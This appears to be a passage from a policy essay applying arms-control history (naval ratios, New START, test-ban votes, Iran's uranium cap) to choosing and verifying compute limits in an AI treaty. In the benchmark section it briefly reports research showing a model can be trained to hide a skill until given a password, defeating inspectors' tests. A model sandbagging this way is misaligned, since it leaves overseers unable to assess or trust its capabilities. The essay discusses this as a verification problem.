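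The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. When American and British experts toured four of its sites in 1991, they saw equipment that looked far too large for vaccine research, and their hosts told them it was for defense. A limit in grams would not have revealed the hidden program, but it would have given the experts an agreed quantity to compare with what they saw. Without one, they were left arguing about motives.

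Chemical weapons were easier to count than biological weapons because nerve agents do not reproduce. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets each state keep up to one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection.

A trained AI model is more like a germ than a nerve agent, since anyone with one copy can make a thousand. A treaty capping the number of dangerous models would have the same problem as one capping grams of anthrax.

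### Fewer weapons or safer ones

Schelling thought that negotiators had come to care too much about numbers of any sort. In a 1985 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), he complained of "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers". He wrote that people assumed smaller numbers were better, but that nobody had given a convincing reason for preferring them apart from saving money.

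Schelling cared about whether a weapon gave its owner a reason to fire first. A missile with ten accurate warheads can threaten several enemy silos, but one or two enemy warheads can destroy it in its silo. In a crisis, two countries armed with such missiles would both be tempted to launch before losing them. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020), Schelling faulted the talks for neglecting features such as accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads per target while the two sides argued over totals. He wanted forces that could survive an attack and retaliate but were of little use for a surprise strike.

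By this standard, a cut in weapons can make things worse. Kissinger gave an example in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time. Under SALT II, about 5,000 Soviet land-based warheads would face 1,054 American launchers, or fewer than five for each. An American proposal to reduce both sides to 2,500 warheads on at most 400 launchers would have raised the ratio to more than six, giving whoever attacked first a better chance.

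Schelling's complaint applies less to limits that take the character of the weapon into account. The START II treaty of 1993, which never took effect, would have set a numerical limit of one warhead on each land-based missile. Krepon considers this close to what Schelling had wanted. Cameron also points out that American leaders used arms control for purposes other than stability, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, so a treaty that counted the wrong things for stability could still be useful to them.

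His criticism applies to AI because two training runs of the same size can produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One might predict the weather and the other might write software for breaking into banks. MIRI's draft agreement allows for this by inviting exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But each exception again depends on the model's purpose, so a rival would have to trust that the model in the medical data center really is for medicine.

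### Four candidates for AI

The table compares four units that a treaty could use for AI.

| Unit | Can a rival observe it? | Is it known before harm? | Does it track danger? | Is it costly to evade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Indirectly, from chips and running time | Yes | Roughly | Yes, for large runs |
| Chip stock | Yes, if the sites are large | Yes | Weakly | Yes, for large stocks |
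| Benchmark score | Only with access to the model | No | For a while | No |
| Time horizon | Only with access to the model | No | Fairly well for office and software work | No |

Of the four measures, a chip stock is the most like a count of missile silos, because data centers are large and a government can count chips before anyone trains anything on them. But a stock measures only what a country could do. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so a low cap would shut down much ordinary business. It would also hurt the United States more than China, since American companies own far more chips. Small stocks are also hard to find. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably detect clusters of 16 H100s, though a cluster that small would need about two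 years at full speed to reach the draft agreement's limit on a training run.

Training compute is the total number of operations that chips perform to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has traveled, with the chips' performance as the speed. Developers need compute to train any model, can estimate the amount before they begin, and can show records of it afterward. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a threshold can also spare universities and small companies from the rules.

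Compute closely tracks one measure of a model's quality, its error in predicting text it has not seen. This error falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law, as developers add compute, data and parameters. Useful and dangerous skills improve less smoothly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared suddenly in larger ones. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly right answers, but a regulator may care only whether the answer is right.

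A benchmark score can quickly lose its meaning, even though it seems to measure ability directly by testing models on a fixed set of problems. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model then solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

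Suppose two governments had agreed in July 2025 to ban any model that scored above 50 percent. They might have expected the ban to matter in several years, but it would have applied within about fourteen months. Epoch had revised the problems in the meantime, so the governments would have needed to agree on which version counted. Scores near 100 percent are also little help in judging which of two later models is more capable.

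Benchmarks are also easy to fail on purpose. Companies normally want high scores, but a treaty that capped scores would give them a reason to seek low ones. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to hide a skill until a user enters a password. A rival's inspectors could test such a model on every problem in the benchmark without finding the skill.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt them. It fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

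*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

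A negotiator could explain a time-horizon limit of 40 hours to a president more easily than a limit in FLOP. But the number depends on choices that a rival could dispute. In METR's 2025 results, requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent cut the best model's time horizon from about an hour to about 15 minutes. Evaluators also have to keep finding longer tasks and paying skilled people to complete them. Most importantly, they need access to the model, so a government cannot test one that it suspects a rival of hiding.

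### Why drafters prefer FLOP

MIRI would ideally limit capability, but it chose to limit compute because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model might already be impossible to contain. Under a capability limit, a laboratory that meant to comply could also break the treaty by accident and find out only when it tested the trained model. With a FLOP limit, engineers can calculate a training run's total in advance and keep it below the limit.

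A rival has the best chance of detecting a model during training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but the finished model fits on a few disks. Observers could likewise watch tests of multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) but could not count the warheads afterward.

Still, better algorithms could make each unit counted under a compute cap more dangerous, as MIRVs did under SALT I. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by MIRI's estimate, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released that August, took about 5 × 10^24. The original GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 by Epoch's estimate, at least four times as much as either, but both newer models are better at mathematics and programming.

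Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, though less directly. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Horizons need not grow in proportion to compute, so the difference between the two rates does not measure algorithmic progress. But it suggests that a government tracking only training compute would have a poor idea of how fast models were improving.

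MIRI responds by proposing to limit algorithms too. Its agreement would restrict research into better training methods, and inspectors would allow only methods that predate the agreement in large permitted runs. Compute would then track ability more closely, because the other main source of progress would have slowed. These restrictions are the equivalent of the MIRV ban that Smith wanted. They are also the hardest part of the agreement to check, because researchers can develop better methods without a building that satellites could photograph. MIRI admits it is gambling that neither old methods at the permitted scale nor secret new ones in smaller runs would be enough to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

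A further objection is that developers can improve a model a great deal after its main training. In an experiment described in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, engineers trained a finished model further by rewarding correct answers, which raised its score on a difficult American mathematics exam from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek later put the cost of the further training for R1 at about $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for the original model. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit on this kind of training, which also applies to models built before the agreement. That closes much of the gap in principle, but smaller training runs are easier to hide.

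The same experiment shows a gain that no limit on training could prevent. When the engineers had the improved model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, its score rose to 86.7 percent without any more training. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so they could also keep finding better ways to use them. The best available response is that such gains require extra compute every time, so a developer who wants them at scale needs many chips. This is a reason to count chips as well as FLOP.

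### A filter or a ceiling

Many people who support compute thresholds want them to do less than a treaty cap would. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends them as a filter that selects models for closer examination, and the European Union's AI Act uses one this way. If the filter catches a harmless model, the regulator can examine it and let it go. A treaty cap has no such second stage, so whenever a model's compute is a poor measure of its danger, the treaty could ban a harmless model or permit a dangerous one.

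Experts are divided even over the milder use. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a paper published by a research center at Oxford, Schuett, Choi and colleagues had 166 experts rate 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement that some thresholds should use training compute averaged only 0.28, and answers to it varied more than answers to any other. Support for thresholds based on capability averaged 1.13. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, with an average rating of 1.20.

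People in private companies tended to reject compute thresholds even as a way of choosing models for further scrutiny. Their average was −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. Companies would face the scrutiny, which may explain part of the difference.

The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average, at 1.56. This is in tension with the preference for capability thresholds, because the experts also agreed, at 1.21, that the limits of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and evaluate. The tension is manageable for a national regulator, which can order a company to hand over a model and then rerun the tests. Neither China nor the United States can order the other's companies to do this. The survey is better evidence about domestic regulation than about a treaty, because Schuett and colleagues did not ask what rival states should count,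 and nearly half of the respondents who gave a location were in the United States or Britain.

The experts did agree, at 1.13, that different thresholds should use different measures. A treaty could, for instance, define illegal runs by FLOP, while both governments track benchmarks and time horizons for signs that legal runs are becoming dangerous. A disputed test score would then be a reason to renegotiate the limit, and neither side would have to use it to prove that the other had cheated.

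## Choosing the value of the limit

Two governments that have agreed to cap training compute still have to set the figure. Negotiators in this position tend to look for a principle before a figure. In a chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's *Focal Points in Negotiation* (2019), Jonas Brown and William Zartman call the first stage the formula phase, in which the parties frame the conflict and the kind of solution they want.

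The talks on conventional forces in Europe, which began in the early 1970s, show how much the principle used to set limits affects what each side must give up. The Soviet Union and its allies had more tanks and guns than NATO. Moscow wanted both sides to cut by the same proportion, while NATO wanted both to end with the same number. If one side had 50,000 tanks and the other 25,000, cutting a fifth from each would leave 40,000 and 20,000. A common limit of 20,000 would require the first side to scrap 30,000 tanks and the second only 5,000. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted NATO's principle in 1988, and in November 1990 the parties signed a treaty containing dozens of figures.

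### Principles with rivals

In *Focal Points in Arms Control*, Troitskiy (2019) concludes from cases like this one that few of the many round numbers in treaties helped the sides reach agreement. He argues that states decide how many weapons they need based on their military plans and the enemies they expect to face. Once they agree on principles, they can agree on the figures fairly easily.

The failed attempt to lower the nuclear limit to about 1,000 warheads supports this view. Officials in Washington and Moscow had two separate arguments for keeping at least 1,000 deployed warheads: a superpower should not have fewer than all the smaller nuclear states combined, and it should have about ten times as many as any one of them. In 2013 President Barack Obama said that the United States could safely cut its deployed warheads by up to a third, which would have lowered the limit from 1,550 to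 about 1,030. Russian officials had themselves mentioned 1,000 as the lowest figure they could consider. But Russia did not endorse the goal, because it objected to American missile defenses. Without an agreed principle about defense, the two sides did not reach a deal even though they had a conspicuous number.

Troitskiy also expects a focal point to be more stable if it has no salient rival. Equal cuts and equal totals are rivals, since each is a respectable idea of fairness. A deal based on one of them can last for decades, but a party that becomes unhappy with it can always appeal to the other.

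Clean examples of the stable kind are hard to find in his chapter. His main candidate is zero, as in a ban on a whole class of weapons, but he concedes that even zero often has rivals, such as "a small number". A better example may be the 5,500-kilometer range that separates strategic missiles from shorter-range ones. It is roughly the distance from Eurasia to North America, so negotiators could take it from a map. Geography provides no such figure for training compute, so a compute limit will almost certainly have rivals.

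### Five battleships to three

The naval conference of 1921–22 is a difficult case for the claim that figures follow easily from a principle. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened it in Washington by proposing that the great naval powers stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had. His principle was that each navy should keep roughly its existing share of strength. By the American count, this gave the United States, Britain and Japan a ratio of 10:10:6, or 5:5:3, but Japan wanted 10:10:7.

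The two sides could accept the same principle and still get different numbers from it. American experts counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them. Japanese experts wanted to count only ships ready to fight, which gave Japan a larger share.

Japan's navy also had a military reason to want a 10:7 ratio, because its planners believed Japan could defend itself at 10:7 but not at 10:6. They assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 10:7, which was slightly too small, and 1.67 times the size at 10:6, which was large enough.

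American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept a ratio of six to ten if it had to. Hughes held firm, and Japan gave way in December 1921. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, so an American fleet would have had to fight far from a well-defended base. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. The treaty, signed in February 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of exactly five to three.

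So the principle came first, as Troitskiy would expect, but the figure took weeks of hard bargaining and a concession on a different subject. The history fits his point about rivals better. Many Japanese officers never accepted existing strength as a fair basis for the limits and thought that a sovereign state should have the same limit as any other. In 1934 a more militarist government demanded equality, failed to get it and gave notice that Japan would leave. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan's ambitions in China contributed more to its withdrawal than any theory of fairness, but the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a simple figure to cite as an insult.

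### 1,550 warheads

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, fits Troitskiy's account much better. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 launchers, and own up to 800 launchers in total. Troitskiy reports that, according to senior negotiators, neither side thought it was giving up much by accepting these ceilings.

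The history of the talks suggests that the warhead limit was easier to agree on than the launcher limit. In July 2009 the two presidents announced a range of 1,500 to 1,675 for warheads and 500 to 1,100 for launchers. The top of the warhead range was about 12 percent above the bottom, while the top of the launcher range was more than double the bottom. The final total of 800 launchers is exactly halfway between 500 and 1,100.

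When the United States and Russia negotiated New START, they had already accepted rough parity in strategic weapons and were adjusting a limit that had been falling for years. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads about 30 percent below the previous treaty's limit of 2,200 and 74 percent below the 6,000 allowed by the one before that. Two governments that want an AI limit would have no accepted idea of parity in AI and no earlier figure to adjust.

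New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, and President Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) records what each side said next. Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and said any new deal must address China's growing arsenal. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

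Hardly anyone in this exchange objected to the number 1,550 itself. The Americans objected on principle to what the limit counted and whom it bound. DiNanno did hint that the United States might deploy more warheads, but he cited the changing security environment. A limit that two states chose as equals seems less suitable to one of them once a third state is catching up.

Lavrov's statement also shows that a government can keep following a numerical limit after the treaty that set it has ended. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, both countries had planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits, so each had a financial reason to stay near them. But this restraint is fragile. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.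 Without inspections, each side also has to guess at the other's total.

Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that by November, Moscow and its military allies regretted that nobody had put Russia's offer into effect. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti that there were no grounds for saying that nuclear arms control talks would resume.

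### Thirty votes out of 51

Negotiations over the vote needed to order an inspection under the nuclear test ban began as a dispute over principle and ended at 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34. Mordechai Melamud, a former official of the test-ban organization, and Rudolf Schuessler describe the dispute in their chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's book. The United States and its allies wanted a "red light" rule, under which an inspection demanded by any member would go ahead unless a large majority of the executive council voted to stop it. Other states feared that the United States would use inspections to spy on them, and insisted on a "green light" rule, under which an inspection would go ahead only if enough members voted for it. Abstentions would make an inspection more likely under the first rule and less likely under the second.

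States still disagreed widely on the figure after the green-light side won, although Troitskiy's reasoning implies that it should have followed easily. Proposals ranged from one-third of the council (17 votes), favored by the United States, to three-quarters (38 votes), favored by Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The states that wanted a high threshold then came down to two-thirds. With the deadline close, the chairman, Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority of 26, which nearly every state accepted. Only China refused, and it proposed 30. Ramaker changed the text to 30 on August 9, 1996.

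The green-light principle settled only which way silence would count, so it left the number open. One-third, one-half, two-thirds and three-quarters are all familiar fractions, but only one-half has a special justification in political theory. Melamud and Schuessler argue that the midpoint worked because each side could accept it for its own reasons. China could call it a fair compromise between two defensible positions, and the Americans could treat it as a convenient place to stop without admitting that 34 had ever been reasonable.

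It also required the Americans to give up very little. Melamud and Schuessler estimate that the United States could count on about 16 votes from North America and Europe, which left 35 members to persuade. A threshold of 26 required ten of them and a threshold of 30 required fourteen. The difference was small for a superpower with clients on every continent. In Washington in 1921, by contrast, one point in the ratio seemed enough to decide a war, and Japan gave it up only for a large concession elsewhere. The laboratory experiments on unequal payoffs also suggest that people settle disputes with a neat number when little depends on it.

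India then blocked the treaty in the negotiating conference for other reasons. The UN General Assembly adopted it anyway, but it has never entered into force. No council has voted on an inspection, so nobody knows whether 30 was a good threshold.

### The figures already proposed for AI

Lawmakers and researchers have already put several compute thresholds in writing. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, though it may try to show that its model is an exception. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2025, California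 passed a law that requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to disclose safety information. New York used the same figure in an act that December.

MIRI is the only one of these drafters to propose a ban. Its figures are much lower, as the table shows.

| Threshold | Where it appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept monitoring |
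| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's draft | Ban on further training of a finished model |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft | Ban on the training run |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the developer |
| 10^26 FLOP | Biden's order (revoked), California, New York | Reporting or disclosure |

MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious limit for the ban because the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous is unknown. It does not claim to know that this figure is right. It wants the world to have the best AI it can without a much greater risk of catastrophe. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect companies and well-funded laboratories. MIRI considers the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

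The parties could set the limit to prevent a superintelligence or to keep every new model below the best existing ones. Someone who worries mainly about lost jobs might prefer the second aim, since even a modest improvement could put many people out of work. MIRI's goal is to prevent a superintelligence, but that goal doesn't imply a particular number, while anyone can estimate the number needed to stay below the best existing models. MIRI therefore recommends staying below that level as a precaution against superintelligence.

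A limit based on frontier models goes out of date during negotiations. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the true rate is higher. It expected its proposed agreement to take effect one to two years after it was written. After two years at the estimated rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The larger figure is about twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, and MIRI meant to set its ban just below that model. MIRI's draft allows the parties to revise the figures, but a delegation that argues for 10^24 FLOP should specify which year's training efficiency it assumes.

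### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft also has a threshold for hardware. Inspectors would monitor clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and anyone could run a smaller one without supervision. MIRI defends this by calculating that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. It does not give the speed it assumes for each chip, but the speed follows from the other numbers. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 16 chips running for 730 days provide

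16 × 730 × 86,400 ≈ 1.01 × 10^9 chip-seconds

Dividing 10^24 operations by the run's total chip-seconds gives about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. That is the H100's maximum speed in a common training format, which means MIRI made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the chips never slow down or stop. At a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, the same run would take five years, and the owner would do better to wait for faster chips.

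The lower thresholds are less secure. The same 16 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training of a finished model, in 73 days at full speed or about six months at 40 percent. They could reach 10^22, above which every run needs approval, in one to three weeks. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break both rules long before coming near the main ban. Lowering the hardware threshold to, say, four chips would quadruple these times, but MIRI already doubts that inspectors could find a cluster of 16.

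A ban with a higher threshold would be easier to monitor. With the same type of chip and the same number of days, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as many chips as one of 10^24. MIRI agrees that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, but chose to give this little weight. A government that trusted its rival less, or feared superintelligence less, might give it more weight, and could then prefer a figure such as 10^25 or 10^26 for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

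### Whether the legal figures are precedents

A precedent can be a focal point simply because everybody has heard of it. The 10^26 threshold may have become one in the United States. California's legislators wrote it into law eight months after Trump revoked the order that made it well known, much as Russia kept citing the 1,550 limit after New START ended.

The case for using these figures is weaker for a treaty with China. They come from the EU, the US federal government, California and New York, and China had no part in choosing them. They also differ by a factor of ten, so no single figure stands out. And they were meant to identify which models need closer scrutiny, not to limit how large models can be.

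Both figures also reflect the AI models that existed when officials chose them. The European threshold was just below the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and would cover similar models. Biden's threshold was above every model then known and would cover only the next generation. Either number would be familiar if a negotiator proposed it as a ceiling in 2026, but it would no longer have the same position relative to the leading models.

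Existing legal thresholds, if used as precedents, would mostly push a limit upward. MIRI's ban starts at a tenth of the level at which European regulators begin to presume systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level at which California asks for disclosure. A company lawyer would ask why two governments should forbid a model that neither Europe nor California considers worth special attention. A negotiator could reply that those laws depend on somebody being able to deal with a dangerous model after it exists, which MIRI doubts, but would then be arguing against the precedent.

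### Drawing a line where nature has none

If no existing figure is suitable, the parties can try to make a new one conspicuous. There is a precedent in the law of the sea. Countries that wanted the oil under their coastal waters claimed the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the land. The shelf's edge is irregular, so the United States later defined the shelf as the seabed out to a depth of 200 meters. Brown and Zartman call this line arbitrary, but it quickly became standard shorthand for the shelf and a new focal point.

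A 1958 convention adopted the 200-meter depth, but added that a country's shelf extended beyond it to wherever the water was shallow enough to exploit. As drilling technology improved, this exception came to matter more than the 200-meter limit. In 1982 governments replaced both with a formula based mainly on distance from the coast. A compute limit with a similar exception, such as permission to exceed 10^24 FLOP "where safety methods allow", would probably fail in the same way.

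States can also weaken a limit by ignoring it. The United States wanted countries to control only the three miles of sea nearest their coasts, partly so that its missile submarines could patrol freely elsewhere. The Soviet Union and the Arab states wanted twelve miles. After a 1958 conference failed to settle the matter, Iceland claimed a twelve-mile fishing zone and four Middle Eastern states claimed twelve-mile territorial seas. By the next conference, in 1960, three miles was no longer a serious option, and the narrowest proposal left was six miles of territorial sea with six more for fishing. That proposal failed by one vote. In AI, each government's own laws and the size of the training runs its companies announce would have a similar effect. If companies were openly training models with 10^27 FLOP while diplomats discussed a limit of 10^24, the lower figure would look less natural every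 month.

A round limit is easier to justify to the public. Melamud and Schuessler note that the public accepts a two-thirds majority without asking why, whereas a majority of 68.73 percent would need explaining. Similarly, a president can defend a limit of 10^24 more easily than one of 8.3 × 10^23, even if a committee's model had produced the second figure.

Splitting the difference is harder with FLOP than with votes because the midpoint depends on the scale. Halfway between 26 and 34 votes is clearly 30. But if one government proposes 10^24 FLOP and the other 10^26, the ordinary average is about 5 × 10^25, while engineers, who think about compute in powers of ten, would say the midpoint is 10^25. The government that proposed 10^26 would get a limit five times higher by insisting on the ordinary average. The parties would do well to agree on how to calculate the midpoint before either proposes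 a number, because afterward each will know which method it prefers.

### The leader and the follower

An equal cap on new models does not make two countries equal if one starts ahead of the other. It does seem to avoid the problem Japan had with the 5:3 naval ratio, since neither country would be agreeing to a smaller number than the other.

The value of the cap affects whether the leader keeps its lead. Suppose the leader's best model took 10^27 FLOP to train and the follower's took 10^26, both have equally good methods, and the treaty lets them keep their existing models. Under a cap of 10^24, neither can train anything as good as those models, so the leader stays ahead for as long as the treaty lasts. Under a cap of 10^27, the follower can catch up and the leader cannot extend its lead. Under a cap of 10^28, both can keep racing, and the country with more chips will probably reach the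 cap first.

Better methods would eventually undo the effect of a low cap. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a new run of 10^24 FLOP would match the old 10^27 model after a little over six years. Both countries could then train such a model, and the leader would lose its advantage. But MIRI's draft would restrict this kind of progress, and the stricter a treaty is about algorithms, the longer it preserves the countries' ranking from when they signed.

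Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think a deal would break down over the value of the limit. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, October 2026), they argue that China will reject any agreement to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* likewise describes Beijing as far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to promise human control of nuclear weapons.

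China's record on nuclear weapons suggests the same. China has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000, and Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) concludes that China has less reason to accept limits. Its diplomats have long said that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News in November that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If that account is accurate, China was willing to keep a far smaller arsenal than the United States in return for a partial American cut. Xi's statement at Shenzhen also left out the usual demand for deep cuts, although this may mean nothing.

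Japan's case also suggests that Goldstein and Salib's claim depends on the word "permanently". Japan accepted an inferior position in 1922 and kept to it for more than a decade. Its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, believed that an unlimited race against American shipyards would leave Japan even further behind. The promise about Pacific fortifications also made the smaller fleet safer than the ratio implied. A follower may accept second place if it would otherwise fall further behind and if it gets something that makes second place less dangerous.

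Whether China sees itself in that position depends on how it expects the race to go. If Chinese leaders think American export controls will keep them short of chips for years, a cap that stops the leader would clearly appeal to them. If they expect to catch up soon, a low cap would deny them a victory they expected. The threat of throttling is presumably meant to push them toward the first belief. It might also convince them that the Americans want a treaty to stay ahead, which American officials would find hard to deny after Bessent's remarks on television.

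The United States, by contrast, objects to a high cap. A cap at the level of its own best models would let China catch up, which American officials have repeatedly said they do not want. The United States might therefore find the low cap that MIRI recommends for safety easier to accept, and China might find it harder, at least while old models remain in use. To win China's agreement, the United States would probably have to offer something beyond the cap itself, as Hughes did with the islands. It could restrict its military use of models trained above the cap, for example, or retire the largest of them. Either promise would need its own counting rules, and finished models are much harder to count than battleships.

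## Writing counting rules that expose a breach

Two governments that have agreed on a figure can still disagree about whether one of them has exceeded it, because they may dispute what the text means, what happened, or how to measure it. Suppose a treaty forbids "large" training runs and a Chinese company trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If Washington calls that run large and Beijing does not, no inspector can settle the dispute. If the treaty instead forbade runs of more than 10^24 FLOP, this one would clearly be allowed.

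The figure doesn't help if Beijing denies that the run took place, or if both governments know about the run but American analysts estimate from the data center's electricity use that it took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A precise limit can even cause arguments about measurement, since nobody would need to tell 0.8 × 10^24 from 1.6 × 10^24 if the limit were only described as "large". The counting rules therefore have to tie the limit to things the other side can observe, and fix the method of measurement before anyone has a result to defend.

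### Iran's 300 kilograms

On July 1, 2019, Iran exceeded the limit on enriched uranium in the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran and the inspectors agreed that it had. The deal let Iran keep up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. About a third of the compound's weight is fluorine, so 300 kilograms of it contain 202.8 kilograms of uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found 205.0 kilograms, about 1 percent over the limit. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) lists 184.1 kilograms in hexafluoride, 10.4 in oxides, 4.3 in fuel assemblies and rods, and 6.2 in scrap. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, confirmed the breach the same day, according to DW's *Iran passes agreed low-enriched uranium limit* (2019).

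The inspectors could be this exact partly because the governments had already argued about what to count. By early 2017 Iran was close to the limit, and some of its uranium was stuck in the pipes of a plant that made fuel powder. The Joint Commission (2017), the body of governments that oversaw the deal, decided to exclude such uranium from the total once it met agreed conditions for being unrecoverable. Iran's official stock then fell by half, as Reuters' *Iran's enriched uranium stock roughly a third of amount allowed* (2017) reported. Shipping about a hundred kilograms abroad would have lowered the count by the same amount.

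Journalists still had trouble with the unit. Reuters reported in its headline that the remaining stock was a third of the amount allowed, while Ynetnews reported that it was half. Half of the 203 kilograms of uranium allowed is about 101 kilograms, which is a third of 300, the limit in kilograms of hexafluoride. Reuters therefore probably compared kilograms of uranium with kilograms of hexafluoride.

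Zarif denied that exceeding the limit was a violation, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*. Iran argued that the deal let it scale back its commitments because the United States had left in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The parties still disagreed about the text, but their dispute concerned a clause on remedies that contained no figure. The other governments could choose their response without first having to establish what Iran had done.

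### A legal explosion that looked illegal

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests caused a much longer dispute. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how the figure came about. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow in 1974, and Kissinger raised the offer to 150 before the Soviets could answer, because the defense secretary had insisted on it. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could easily have monitored any of the three limits.

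The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, limited tests to 150 kilotons from March 31, 1976, and left each side to check compliance with its own national technical means. Seismometers all over the world would detect an explosion of that size, so neither side could hide one. But for more than a decade, the two governments disagreed about how to convert seismic readings into kilotons, although nobody seriously disputed what 150 kilotons meant.

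An underground explosion sends compression waves, called P waves, through the Earth. Analysts take the logarithm of the wave's height, correct it for distance and average the results from many stations. This gives a magnitude, written *m*, on a scale where one extra unit means a wave ten times as high. Analysts then read the yield from a curve fitted to past explosions of known yield, which for the Americans were mostly their own tests in Nevada.

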